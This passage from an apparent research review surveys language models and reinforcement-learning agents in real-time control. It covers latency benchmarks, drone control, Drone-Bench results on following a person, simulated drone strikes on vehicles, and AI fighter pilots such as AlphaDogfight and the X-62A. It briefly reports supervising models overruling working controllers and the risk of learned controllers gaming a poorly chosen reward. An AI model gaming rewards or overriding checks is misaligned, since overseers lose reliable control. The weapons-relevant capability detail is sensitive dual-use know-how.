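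| GPT-5.4 | 1.46 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.86 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Scripted bot | under 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

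When the game paused to wait for each move, Gemini was by far the best player and scored more than twice as much as the scripted bot. In both live versions, the bot beat every language model. The medium-sized models also overtook Gemini at 250 milliseconds, because their modest performance dropped only a little while Gemini's dropped sharply. The smallest models were faster still, but they played badly even when the game waited. Live play requires both speed and skill, so a test that pauses the game can rank the players in the wrong order.

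The delay made Gemini less accurate and easier to hit. Its shooting accuracy was 82 per cent when the game waited for it, 61 per cent at 250 milliseconds and 23 per cent at 40 milliseconds. A turret that locked on to its character hit it 31 per cent of the time when the game waited and 89 per cent of the time in the fastest game.

Scores fell less in the levels where models fought each other. GPT-5.4 dropped from 0.54 to 0.33 in a four-way fight at 40 milliseconds, and the weakest models gained slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the decline of the stronger opponents, since every model in these fights was slow. An aircraft facing a learned pilot would not have a slow opponent.

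Fast and slow models differ in more than speed, so Wang and colleagues tested whether delay causes the losses by artificially slowing down one model, Qwen-3.5 27B, in the 250-millisecond game. It averaged 0.33 across the four levels with no added delay, 0.29 with an extra quarter of a second, 0.18 with one second and 0.12 with three seconds. Because the model stayed the same, the delay must have caused the fall.

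### When better decisions arrive too late

Wang and colleagues then tried several common ways to improve an agent. In the cooperative level, they first gave one copy of Gemini the views of all four characters and had it command them together. When the game waited for the model, central control improved the team's coordination and score, but it also raised the median delay from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds. At 250 milliseconds most of the gain disappeared, and at 40 milliseconds central control helped little or not at all and could do worse than four separate players.

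They also gave Gemini a memory and several rounds of reasoning before each action, which raised the delay to 5.9 seconds. These additions improved its score when the game waited, but helped only marginally at 250 milliseconds and made it do worse at 40 milliseconds. Adding depth readings and sound raised Gemini's team score from 0.78 to 0.85 when the game waited, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 at 250 milliseconds, a difference within the margin of error.

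By contrast, memory and reasoning raised the small Qwen model's delay only from about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The model kept some of the benefit at 250 milliseconds, where its team score rose from 0.00 to 0.05. The extra reasoning helped as long as it finished before the situation changed. In air combat, the time available would vary from moment to moment, and would be long during the approach but very short once the aircraft began to turn against each other.

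The effect of delay also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues added live clocks to two older test environments, a building task and a cooking task. At 40 milliseconds, Gemini's success rate fell from 45 to 40 per cent in the building task and stayed at 55 per cent in the cooking task. In the shooting game it fell from 70 to 5 per cent. Delay would matter less on a patrol route, which is closer to the cooking task, than in a dogfight, which is closer to the shooting game.

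The game probably exaggerates the penalty for an aircraft in one way, because a character without a new command stops moving, while an autopilot would keep following its last one. But flying has difficulties that the arena lacks, such as stalls and running out of fuel.

### Language models on real drones

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task closer to flying an aircraft. The models made every decision for a drone while a conventional controller kept it stable. At each step, the model saw a picture from the drone's camera and chose one of four actions: fly towards a point in the picture, turn, stop and think, or report that it had arrived.

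Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best at reaching a visible, stationary target, succeeding in 87.5 per cent of simulated flights against 55 per cent for GPT-5. When the target was moving and started out of view, GPT-5 did better, succeeding in 65 per cent of flights against Gemini's 47.5 per cent. Gemini took 3.5 seconds per step and GPT-5 took 1.4, and Park and colleagues attribute the reversal to this difference in latency. That is plausible, but a comparison of a few models can't rule out other differences between them as the cause.

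They then trained a much smaller model, with two billion parameters, specifically for drone control. It took 0.6 seconds per step. Its success rate in simulation rose from 0 to 31 per cent, below Gemini's overall 64 per cent, but it outperformed the leading models on a real drone, where delays hurt performance more than they had in the simulator.

Language models keep time poorly, and even a simple hover can show this. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), a model flew a real drone on a mission to take off, hold position and land. It had no wait command, so for several flights the model was prompted to keep re-reading the drone's instruments until five seconds had actually passed.

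### Faster models and newer tests

Smaller, more specialised models can reduce the delay. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-4 E4B by reinforcement learning on the single-character level of their game. Its score at 250 milliseconds rose from 0.00 to 0.14 with almost no change in latency, but the scripted bot scored 0.37. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) compared language models with a small program that learned to imitate a better decision-maker. The language models were much slower and played far worse. The small program could answer within a single step of the game, but it made poorer choices in situations its own play had led to.

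Other researchers are trying to teach language models to budget their time. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) trains a model in games that continue while it thinks. If the model hasn't chosen an action before the next step, it loses its chance to act, and the time limit tightens during training. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) has a model reason and practise between games, then uses the results to guide a faster player during play.

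Better hardware would help with only part of the problem. A decision may be slow because the computer produces tokens slowly or because the model needs too many of them. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) isolates the second cause by advancing its games a fixed amount for each token the model writes, however fast the computer is. Running the model on a faster chip therefore doesn't improve its score, but reaching good decisions in fewer tokens does.

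The most recent models still struggle to act in real time. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small games that a model plays with a mouse and keyboard. In one, the player must type a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving. At normal speed and the highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra passed 9 per cent of the games and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 per cent. Astra's score rose to 57 per cent when the games ran 64 times slower and to 75 per cent when they paused for each action.

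Cutting latency by a factor of 64 means halving it six times. If a model that much faster played as well as Astra does in the slowed games, it would recover most of the performance Astra loses to delay. Even with unlimited time, Astra would still fail a quarter of the games. Aggarwal and Welleck designed the games to penalise delay, so the 9 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often Astra would fail at tasks in general. The comparison between speeds is more informative because the task stays the same.

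Asking Astra to reason harder raised its score in the live games only from 8 to 9 per cent, compared with a rise from 58 to 66 per cent in versions without time pressure. When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed Astra to write code, it passed 31 per cent of the live games, because its scripts could monitor the screen and click while the model was still working on its next reply.

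## Language models that build and supervise controllers

A language model doesn't have to react quickly if it can write software that does, as GPT-6 Astra did in Aggarwal and Welleck's games. A model in charge of an aircraft could likewise write a control program, train a controller, or give high-level commands to an existing one. In tests on robots and small drones, models have done far better this way than when they controlled the motors directly. But most of those machines were slow and had no opponent, and the models often lost track of where the machine was or overruled software that was working well.

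### What the model still has to do in flight

If a controller issues 50 commands a second, as PHANG-MAN did, and the language model supervising it takes 2 to 8 seconds to reply, the controller has to issue 100 to 400 commands between replies without new guidance from the model.

A language model that writes a control program can finish it before take-off. The program is in effect a scripted bot written by a language model, and it may do badly in situations it was not written to handle. The model could monitor the flight and rewrite the code, but a rewrite takes at least as long as any other reply, so the latency problem returns.

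A language model that trains a learned controller also finishes its work before the flight. It chooses the reward, the simulated practice environment and the design of the network, starts the training and inspects the result. If the controller has a flaw, the model has to train it again, because the behaviour is spread across all the numbers in the network and can't be fixed by editing a line of code.

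The model does the most work when it gives high-level commands. Every few seconds it picks a direction, a destination or a ready-made skill, and the controller carries it out. The model must track the situation throughout and detect when the controller is failing. If it runs in a distant data centre, it also needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, whereas a written program or a trained network can run on the aircraft's own computer.

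### Writing control programs

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of four employees with little experience of robots spent a day programming robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other. That team also told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot followed the faulty command as written, and an organiser had to grab it.

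Claude Opus 4.1, the model the team used, could not do the job alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, had Opus 4.7 repeat the programming tasks. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the faster team.

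Its program for fetching the ball still failed, as the human teams' programs had. The robot got behind the ball but pushed it clumsily. To push the ball well, a program has to measure how far it has strayed after each push and adjust the next one. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that worked, so the hardware was not the obstacle. The speed comparison is also with beginners and mostly covers connecting to sensors and reading their data.

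Models have written software for real drones too. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) describes how an AI model wrote all the code for a drone control station with mapping, mission planning and safety rules. The station ran on board a real drone in flight. In *drone bench*, a personal project unrelated to Andon Labs' similarly named test, Holder had models write the lower-level loop that tilts a drone, moves it sideways and levels it again. Older models usually got the structure right but struggled to find settings that made the drone fly well. Claude 4.6 models did better, though not every time.

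Berman and colleagues provide the clearest comparison with direct control, because they also let models write Python controllers for their simulated robots. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far worse than the best Claude models at setting a four-legged robot's motors directly, but they wrote balancing programs of similar quality to those models' programs. The best programs kept the robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which the team considered long enough to show stable balance.

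Newer models owed much of their lead to retries. In the simpler control tasks, first attempts were about equally good across most generations, but the newer models improved more after feedback on what went wrong. Berman and colleagues reset the robot after each failure, and only a few models achieved a robust balance on the first try. A developer with a good simulator can allow unlimited retries, but an aircraft can't restart a fight against an unfamiliar enemy.

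### Training a controller

Human engineers use reinforcement learning to train AI pilots, so a language model that could run such training well would have a way to produce a pilot for dogfighting. So far, on the simple control tasks, nearly all the models have trained controllers that scored worse than the ones they wrote in Python. The main exception was GPT-5.4 in the pinball game, where it was the only model that consistently trained a competent player, although it did relatively poorly with the other methods.

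For the legged robots, each model had four hours and a graphics processor to train a controller, and could set the reward, the training environment and the network. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview most consistently trained good controllers, but no trained controller got the humanoid robot up from the floor.

Berman and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the number of choices that depend on one another. A model has to choose a numerical measure of success, and if it chooses badly, the controller may learn to score well without doing the job. This mistake may appear only after a long training run, whereas an error in a written program shows up as soon as the program runs. The test also limited networks to 200,000 parameters and any single run to a third of the session. Models with more time and computing power might do better, so these results are weak evidence of a fixed limit.

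### Giving commands to an existing controller

Trained walking controllers are available for most commercial four-legged robots. Berman and colleagues gave the models one that accepts joystick-style commands to move forward, move sideways or turn. The controller moved the legs, while the model used pictures from the robot's camera to choose where to walk. The eleven tests included finding a marked table, getting through a maze, and returning to the starting point after the markers along the route had vanished.

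The team combined the results into a score from 0 to 100. Mythos Preview scored 54 with reasoning at its highest setting and 40 at a low setting. Opus 4.6 scored between 38 and 40, both without reasoning and with reasoning at its highest setting. Partial progress earns points, so a score of 54 does not mean the model completed 54 per cent of the tasks. This is still better than the results under direct control, where models rarely finished a task with the arm and never got the humanoid to stand up.

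The models' main weakness was keeping track of the robot's position. With a real robot dog, every model failed to complete one loop of an office corridor. Some steered the robot past the opening where it should have turned. Others acted as if it had entered a new corridor when it hadn't, turned it again and sent it in the wrong direction. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards a reflection of the target table in a glass door until the researchers stopped it. Nobody was trying to deceive the model in that test, but an enemy using decoys would be.

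Every configuration tested scored higher when a line of text gave the robot's heading. Aircraft already carry instruments for heading and position, so a model's difficulty tracking its heading might matter less in the air than in a corridor, unless an enemy jams satellite navigation.

Instruments would help less with long plans. In one test the models had to plan a whole route from a map, without a camera, before the robot moved. Practice runs helped on a simple L-shaped corridor, but on a harder course neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after 20 practice runs. When Berman and colleagues deleted most of the history from the robot-arm tests, most models' scores barely changed, which suggests that the models had been relying on the last few steps. The strategic drift that Wu and Hu described in StarCraft II may be a similar problem over a longer period.

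Developers have begun to package this arrangement for drones. *AerialClaw* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework that gives the model the mission, a list of available skills, a summary of the sensor readings and a record of earlier events. The model then selects one skill, such as taking off, flying to a waypoint or looking for an object. A separate program checks the request against the permitted skills, the allowed values and the drone's permitted flight area, and sends critical commands to a person for approval. The autopilot then flies the manoeuvre, and the model receives the result before it selects another skill.

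Li and colleagues tested their system only in simulation, on tasks such as patrolling a few waypoints and reporting what was there, and left real flight to future work. They describe working demonstrations but give no success rates, so the paper is better evidence of how to connect a model to a drone than of how well a model would command one. Checks that block forbidden commands can't supply a command the model fails to give. Park and colleagues found that small open models navigated well but often failed to follow the required reply format or to end the task at the right time.

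### When a supervisor does harm

Adding a language model to supervise a good controller can make the controller perform worse. Berman and colleagues controlled a robot arm with MolmoAct, a trained network that turns camera pictures and a written instruction into arm movements. At each step MolmoAct proposed a movement, and a language model could accept, change or replace it. All the language models they tested completed far more kitchen tasks this way than alone. But on the 40 standard tasks, they all did substantially worse than MolmoAct without a supervisor.

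Mythos Preview, the strongest model at direct control of the arm, did more harm on the standard tasks than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overruled MolmoAct too often. The ranking changed on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete by itself. Several supervisors improved on its performance, but only Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts. Older Claude models followed MolmoAct about as often when it was failing as when it was succeeding, so good judgement does not explain why they followed it on the standard tasks. Each model had only 36 attempts at the new tasks, which is enough to show a large effect but not to rank models that performed similarly.

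Whether supervision is worth having therefore depends on how often the controller meets something that it can't handle. If u is the share of such situations, a supervisor improves the overall result when:

u × (gain in unfamiliar situations) > (1 − u) × (loss in familiar situations)

A supervisor that raised the success rate by 20 percentage points in unfamiliar situations but lowered it by 10 points in familiar ones would improve the overall rate only if more than a third of situations were unfamiliar. An enemy would try to create unfamiliar situations, which strengthens the case for a supervisor in combat. But the robot arm stayed still while the model produced its decision. In a dogfight, even a correct override could arrive too late, which would reduce the gain.

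### Drone-Bench

Drone-Bench, the benchmark from Anthropic and Andon Labs' Project Pilot, tests whether a model can write all the software that a slow indoor drone needs to find and follow a person. Andon Labs also considered letting models choose each movement, but said in the LessWrong discussion *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding* that this made the drone much too slow to follow anyone and that models were "really bad at this".

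In simulation, Andon Labs separately scores the five sub-tasks, from mapping the office to keeping the person in view. Staff wrote the baseline software with coding agents. They were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, so the baseline is a reasonable effort that specialists could probably beat.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models in the original test. Over ten simulated runs, it reached the baseline at least once on four of the five sub-tasks, but its average result reached the baseline on only three. On the fifth sub-task, mapping, its best result was about 47 per cent of the baseline. In one run, the model checked its own work by building a rough copy of the test environment and using it to find bugs before submitting its software.

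When Anthropic and Andon Labs tried Fable 5's software on the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the baseline software did. But it couldn't get from one room to another, and it once mistook a wall for a doorway and flew the drone into it. Errors in the map had caused errors in locating and steering the drone, even though Fable 5 had passed both sub-tasks in simulation. Scores on separate sub-tasks can therefore overstate how well the whole system will work.

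Newer models have since closed most or all of the gap. Bloj (2026), in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*, reported on 21 September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass the benchmark, outperforming a human operator with AI assistance on the five tasks. 世界新聞網's *危險無人機？*, a Chinese-language report that draws on the American site SFGATE, gives a slightly weaker result, with both Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 above 90 per cent and almost level with the human-written code. The two accounts may use different measures. Either way, mapping went from less than half the baseline to near or above it within a few months, which supports Anthropic's expectation that success on the whole task would look sudden.

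Andon Labs' video shows the drone following its target from room to room, which Fable 5 had failed to do. One successful flight on film is weak evidence of reliability, and OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* describes the flying as "(mostly) human-free". Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, says the company does not build weapons and runs such tests to inform the public. Some critics doubt this account of its motives.

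### What the six-month lag can predict

Average results on Drone-Bench trail the best results by six months, so Fable 5's average performance in mid-2026 roughly matched the best single runs of earlier models at the start of the year.

Much of this gap comes from counting the best of several attempts. If a model has probability p of reaching the baseline in one run, then over ten independent runs:

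probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If p is 10 per cent, the model has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and if p is 20 per cent, the chance is 89 per cent. A model can therefore appear to have mastered a sub-task that it usually fails. A complete mission is harder because all five parts have to work on the same flight. Even if each part worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the mission would succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

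The lag supports a rough forecast, but only for similar tasks with the same slow drone in the same kind of office. If the lag holds and a model first passes in September 2026, its successors should pass on average by about March 2027. The forecast is based on one benchmark over a short period, and the lag could grow if the last failures are the hardest to remove.

Matching the baseline on average is also a low standard for a dangerous machine, because a good average can hide occasional crashes. A military buyer would want to know how bad the worst flights are. Anthropic expects that once models pass such baselines, their users will feel pressure to treat human oversight as a burden. If that pressure begins with the first impressive demonstration, it will come about half a year before average performance reaches the same level.

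The lag is counted from a model's first success at a task, so it can't be used to predict when that first success will come. No language model's software has yet succeeded at air combat against a capable opponent.

### From an office to a fight

Later simulations removed some of the advantages of an office, which has still air, good light and no enemy. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), five models wrote flight software for a small drone that had to hit a particular vehicle despite wind and noisy sensors. At each level of difficulty, every model had five series of 12 launches and could revise its software after each launch.

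Claude Opus 5 did best. Its software hit a parked vehicle in bright colours on 80 per cent of launches. The rate fell to 47 per cent when the vehicle moved at road speed, and to 30 per cent with clutter beside the road. When the vehicle's colours stood out less from the background, Opus 5 hit on 8 per cent of launches and the other four models never hit. None of the five models could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it. Over all nine levels, Opus 5 succeeded on 20 per cent of its 540 launches.

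These scores include the early launches in each series, so a model's final software may have been better than its average. Astra and Fable 5.1 were not tested and may do better. But nearly all of the success came against targets that took no evasive action, and combat software has to hit targets that do. The tests were also run only in simulation, and Anthropic regards hardware testing as essential for anything that must work reliably on a battlefield.

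Language models are also much slower than learned controllers. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* describes MonoRace, a racing drone from Delft University of Technology with a learned controller and a single camera. It sends commands to its propellers 500 times a second and has reached 102 kilometres per hour. At a 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi, it flew two laps in 16.56 seconds, faster than three former human world champions. A language model that takes 2 to 8 seconds to reply could have answered two to eight times in that time.

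Human researchers designed MonoRace and trained it for that kind of course. A language model would not need to be fast to do the same work, but the controllers that language models trained in Berman and colleagues' study were far less capable than MonoRace. A fighter flying at 300 metres per second is also about ten times as fast as MonoRace.

Jamming could cut off a model that sends high-level commands from the ground, leaving the aircraft to follow its last instruction or a rule for lost contact. Onboard software would keep running, but it might lose satellite navigation and have to work out its position from cameras and other sensors. Fable 5 failed at a version of that task indoors without any interference.

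Language models might be more useful between missions, when they have minutes or hours to work. Opus 4.7 needed less than ten minutes for programming work that had taken people three hours. If drones met a new kind of decoy in the morning, a model could in principle rewrite their software by the afternoon. But in Anthropic's simulations, the models could already revise their work after every launch, using a flight record and camera pictures, and they still failed against decoys.

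## Fighter pilots trained by reinforcement learning

Human engineers have taken reinforcement learning much further than language models have. The AI pilots they trained beat people in simulated dogfights in 2020, and since December 2022 AI pilots have flown real fighters, always with a person in the cockpit. Flying skills learned in simulation have carried over well to real aircraft. Tests have been slower to include real sensors and real opponents, and none of these flights has involved a live weapon.

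### What goes into training

Pope and colleagues describe the method in detail in their account of PHANG-MAN, Lockheed Martin's entry in the AlphaDogfight Trials. The program receives the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, its own thrust, fuel and the angle at which air meets its wings, and the opponent's turn rate and damage. It outputs four control settings.

To learn from this, the program needs a score. The simulator awards points only for damage, which builds up for as long as the opponent stays inside the narrow cone of the simulated gun:

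damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

The damage rate is 1 at 500 feet and falls to zero at 3,000 feet. The damage cone covers only about one direction in 13,000, so an untrained agent that moves the controls at random almost never hits anything. Without hits, there is no way to tell which of its actions were better.

Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for getting into a good position, a technique called reward shaping. For the fighting style that aims for the opponent's tail, the position reward at each step is roughly:

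behind the opponent: 1 − (angle between own nose and the opponent ÷ 180)

in front of the opponent: −1

An aircraft behind its opponent earns a full point if it points straight at the opponent and nothing if it points directly away. An aircraft in front loses a point whichever way it faces. Either can lose up to 4 more points for flying low. Half of that penalty applies at 1,300 feet, which warns the program before the aircraft reaches 1,000 feet, where the simulator counts it as lost.

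Reward shaping speeds up learning, but it also builds in the designers' opinion of how to fly well. For PHANG-MAN's other two styles, the designers dropped the reward for being behind the opponent, and those programs learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

The part of PHANG-MAN that switches between styles has its own reward, and two late designs suggest that adding penalties to that reward helps. One design rewarded only gun positions and won 91 more of its 300 test fights than it lost. The other also penalized pointing the wrong way or flying low, and its two versions won 119 and 126 more than they lost. The designs also used different starting positions in training, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

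A program that always repeats its best move so far may never discover a better one. PHANG-MAN's training method, called soft actor-critic, deals with this by giving credit for variety:

quantity to maximise = expected sum of (reward + α × entropy)

Entropy measures how widely the program spreads its choices, and α sets how much entropy counts. The program can settle on one action where rewards are high, but it gains more by trying different ones where they are low. Each fighting style took up to a month to train, and the switching program took up to a week. One training machine ran 21 copies of the simulator at once.

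### Why it fights copies of itself

A single training run contains tens of thousands of fights, far more than human pilots could supply. A scripted opponent can fight that many, but the program learns only how to beat that script. In self-play, the program fights copies and earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

PHANG-MAN first trained against easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more often than losing, Pope and colleagues added its own earlier versions, its individual fighting styles and imitations of other teams' programs, about thirty opponents in all. It faced the hardest ones most often but still sometimes faced the easy ones.

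The variety mattered because no single style was best against every opponent. The more cautious of the two shooting styles averaged 28 wins against the most aggressive versions of PHANG-MAN and 22 against the most defensive ones. The riskier style did slightly better against the defensive versions than the aggressive ones.

PHANG-MAN's first version won 157 of 300 test fights and lost 105. The version Lockheed Martin entered in the final won 191 and lost 57, and the rest were draws. The three test opponents were an early PHANG-MAN and two of its individual fighting styles, which the team picked because they resembled its competitors' earlier programs. The scores show clear progress, but they are a weaker guide to how PHANG-MAN would do against an unfamiliar opponent.

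Self-play also works for teams. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained programs flying simulated F-16s to attack, to try to get behind an enemy and to flee. They then trained a commander program to choose among these behaviours. The programs could use information about the whole battle during training, but afterwards each aircraft acted independently. Teams of ten aircraft using the commander won 80 per cent of their fights against teams of the same size. The enemy aircraft used the same three behaviours but chose among them at random with fixed probabilities, so the result mainly shows the value of choosing the right behaviour for the situation.

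### Adding limits before real flight

A penalty for flying low discourages an AI pilot from doing so but does not prevent it. Several versions of PHANG-MAN occasionally lost test fights by dropping below the minimum altitude. The version used in the final never did so in its 300 test fights, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 100, which would be unacceptable in a crewed jet.

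Engineers therefore also place limits outside the neural network, where they can check them separately. The X-62A's safety filter, for example, blends the pilot's commands with a backup turn. Singletary and colleagues designed it to check that the turn would stay within every limit and end in a condition the aircraft can hold indefinitely, such as level flight. The filter does not depend on how the pilot program works, because it checks only where the aircraft would go.

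Many older safety systems take over completely when they detect danger, which would end a dogfight each time. Blending the safety system's commands with the learned pilot's would let the pilot keep fighting near a limit. The filter depends on an accurate model of the aircraft, since a wrong prediction could make an unsafe position look safe.

The filter first flew a year after the X-62A's first dogfights. In April 2026 the Air Force tested further safety rules on the aircraft in a project called HAVE HOLIDAYS. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes the project as preventing autonomous aircraft from breaking limits that their users set.

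### AlphaDogfight

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. DeMay, White and colleagues explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) that the contest prepared the way for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger DARPA programme that uses dogfighting to build trust in combat autonomy.

Eight teams reached the three-day final event in August 2020. They first fought programs written by the organisers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and then each other. The best four went into a knockout with 20 rounds in each match. Heron Systems, a defence contractor from Maryland, won the event, ahead of Lockheed Martin, Aurora Flight Sciences and PhysicsAI (DARPA, 2020).

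Heron's program beat PHANG-MAN in the final and then fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. Johns Hopkins APL reported that the program won 5–0. It often won by facing its opponent and shooting, a difficult attack that fighter pilots do not typically try, according to GTRI, a Georgia research institute that entered its own program. GTRI also points out that pilots rarely train in virtual reality, so the setting was unfamiliar to Banger.

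Five straight wins do not prove that a program is much better than its opponent. If the fights were independent, a program that won only 55 per cent of the time would still win all five about once in 20 attempts. But PHANG-MAN also won all five of its fights against a human, and it is unlikely that both programs were merely lucky. PHANG-MAN lost the final to the other program, so beating a good human pilot 5–0 did not mean it was the best pilot in the contest.

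The contest was much easier than combat, mainly because of the information the programs received. They were given the opponent's exact position and roll rate, even when a human pilot would have lost sight of it. They never had to search for it or distinguish it from friendly aircraft. They did not have to fire, because the simulator counted damage whenever the opponent was in the cone. Each program faced one opponent of a known type, and neither aircraft had missiles.

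The programs also followed fewer rules than a pilot in training. Defense News reports that the developers had not yet trained them to follow safety guidelines, including those that keep pilots from damaging the aircraft. In a simulator, a program that takes head-on shots at close range risks only losing the round. Developers had to teach similar programs to keep their distance before they could fly a real F-16 against another one.

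### Dogfights over Edwards

ACE moved to the X-62A in December 2022. Defense Daily reported 12 AI-driven flights that month, with software from DARPA's programme and the Air Force Research Laboratory. More flights followed in April 2023, and in September the X-62A spent two weeks fighting a crewed F-16. ACE's official total for the whole period is 21 flights.

The test team built up the risk gradually. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes Maryann Karlen of the Air Force Test Pilot School as saying that the aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones and ended with nose-to-nose passes. The Air Force's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would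 have covered that distance in just over a second.

Two human pilots aboard the X-62A monitored it and switched between AI pilots. They could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to take over during the dogfights. Avoiding collisions at dogfighting speeds is an achievement for a program that learned mostly in simulation, and it is the best-supported result of the series.

It is much harder to judge whether the AI fought well. DARPA and the Air Force said it performed well but declined to tell Defense News how often it won. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the purpose was to show that such programs could be tested safely. That is a reasonable aim for a first trial, but outsiders have no score to compare with those from AlphaDogfight.

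The team could also change the software quickly, sometimes loading new versions onto the X-62A in flight. Kohler counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. One ACE team used a liquid time-constant network, a type of neural network whose units react faster or slower depending on their input. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* reports that the team took it from training to live flight within six months.

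The X-62A flew against a real F-16 but did not have to find it. The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* reports that the two aircraft exchanged data directly throughout the test. The X-62A therefore knew its opponent's position roughly as PHANG-MAN had in the simulator, but an enemy would not send it this data.

### Missile evasion and infrared intercepts

In a project called HAVE REMY, Lockheed Martin's tactical AI flew the X-62A to practise escaping from missiles. The company announced the flights on 23 February 2026, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*. The AI had never controlled the aircraft directly before, according to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*.

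SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes how engineers and students at the Test Pilot School trained missile-dodging software in simulations with randomly varied conditions and flew only the best versions. Human pilots took off, handed over control with a tablet computer and stood by to take it back. The aircraft then flew real manoeuvres against simulated missiles. SlashGear doesn't report how many missiles the aircraft escaped. Even if it escaped them all, its chances against real missiles would depend on how closely the simulated ones resembled them.

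The next project, HAVE HEAT, gave the AI a real sensor. In April 2026 the X-62A carried a Legion Pod, which detects the heat of other aircraft, and the AI used the pod's readings to intercept a crewed T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. In this test an intercept meant flying into a position suited to an attack, without firing. A safety pilot was aboard, as on the aircraft's other AI flights.

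In HAVE HEAT, the AI also locked onto the target itself. Chase Kohler, the Air Force's spokesman at Edwards, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*) that human operators had done this in earlier dogfights while the AI flew. The War Zone points out that an infrared sensor also helps in combat because it sends out no signal that could warn the target, and radio jamming doesn't affect it.

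New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains why tests with live sensors came so late. Engineers prefer to test one problem at a time, and if an AI pilot fails while using noisy sensor data, they can't easily tell whether the sensor or the flying was at fault. Simulated targets let them check the flying first.

Lockheed Martin makes both the pod and the AI, and it published the number of intercepts but not the number of attempts. The Air Force separately confirmed that the X-62A had intercepted a real aircraft using live infrared data. Neither account mentions the T-38 trying to escape. HAVE HEAT is therefore good evidence that an AI pilot can use a real sensor to intercept another aircraft, but only weak evidence about how it would perform if that aircraft resisted.

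Kohler expects technicians to finish installing a new radar on the X-62A by the end of 2026, and more elaborate tests to begin in early 2027.

### VENOM and the AIR programme

The X-62A is one of a kind, so the Air Force has converted six ordinary F-16s under its VENOM project. According to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, the aircraft made their first check flights in June. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an AI pilot had begun flying one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. An added kit connects the AI to the controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and a human pilot can retake control with a switch.

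On VENOM's first AI-controlled flight, a test pilot took off, gave control to the software and took control back to land. DARPA mentions no real or simulated opponent. So far VENOM has shown that the connection between the software and the aircraft works, but it has not yet tested air combat.

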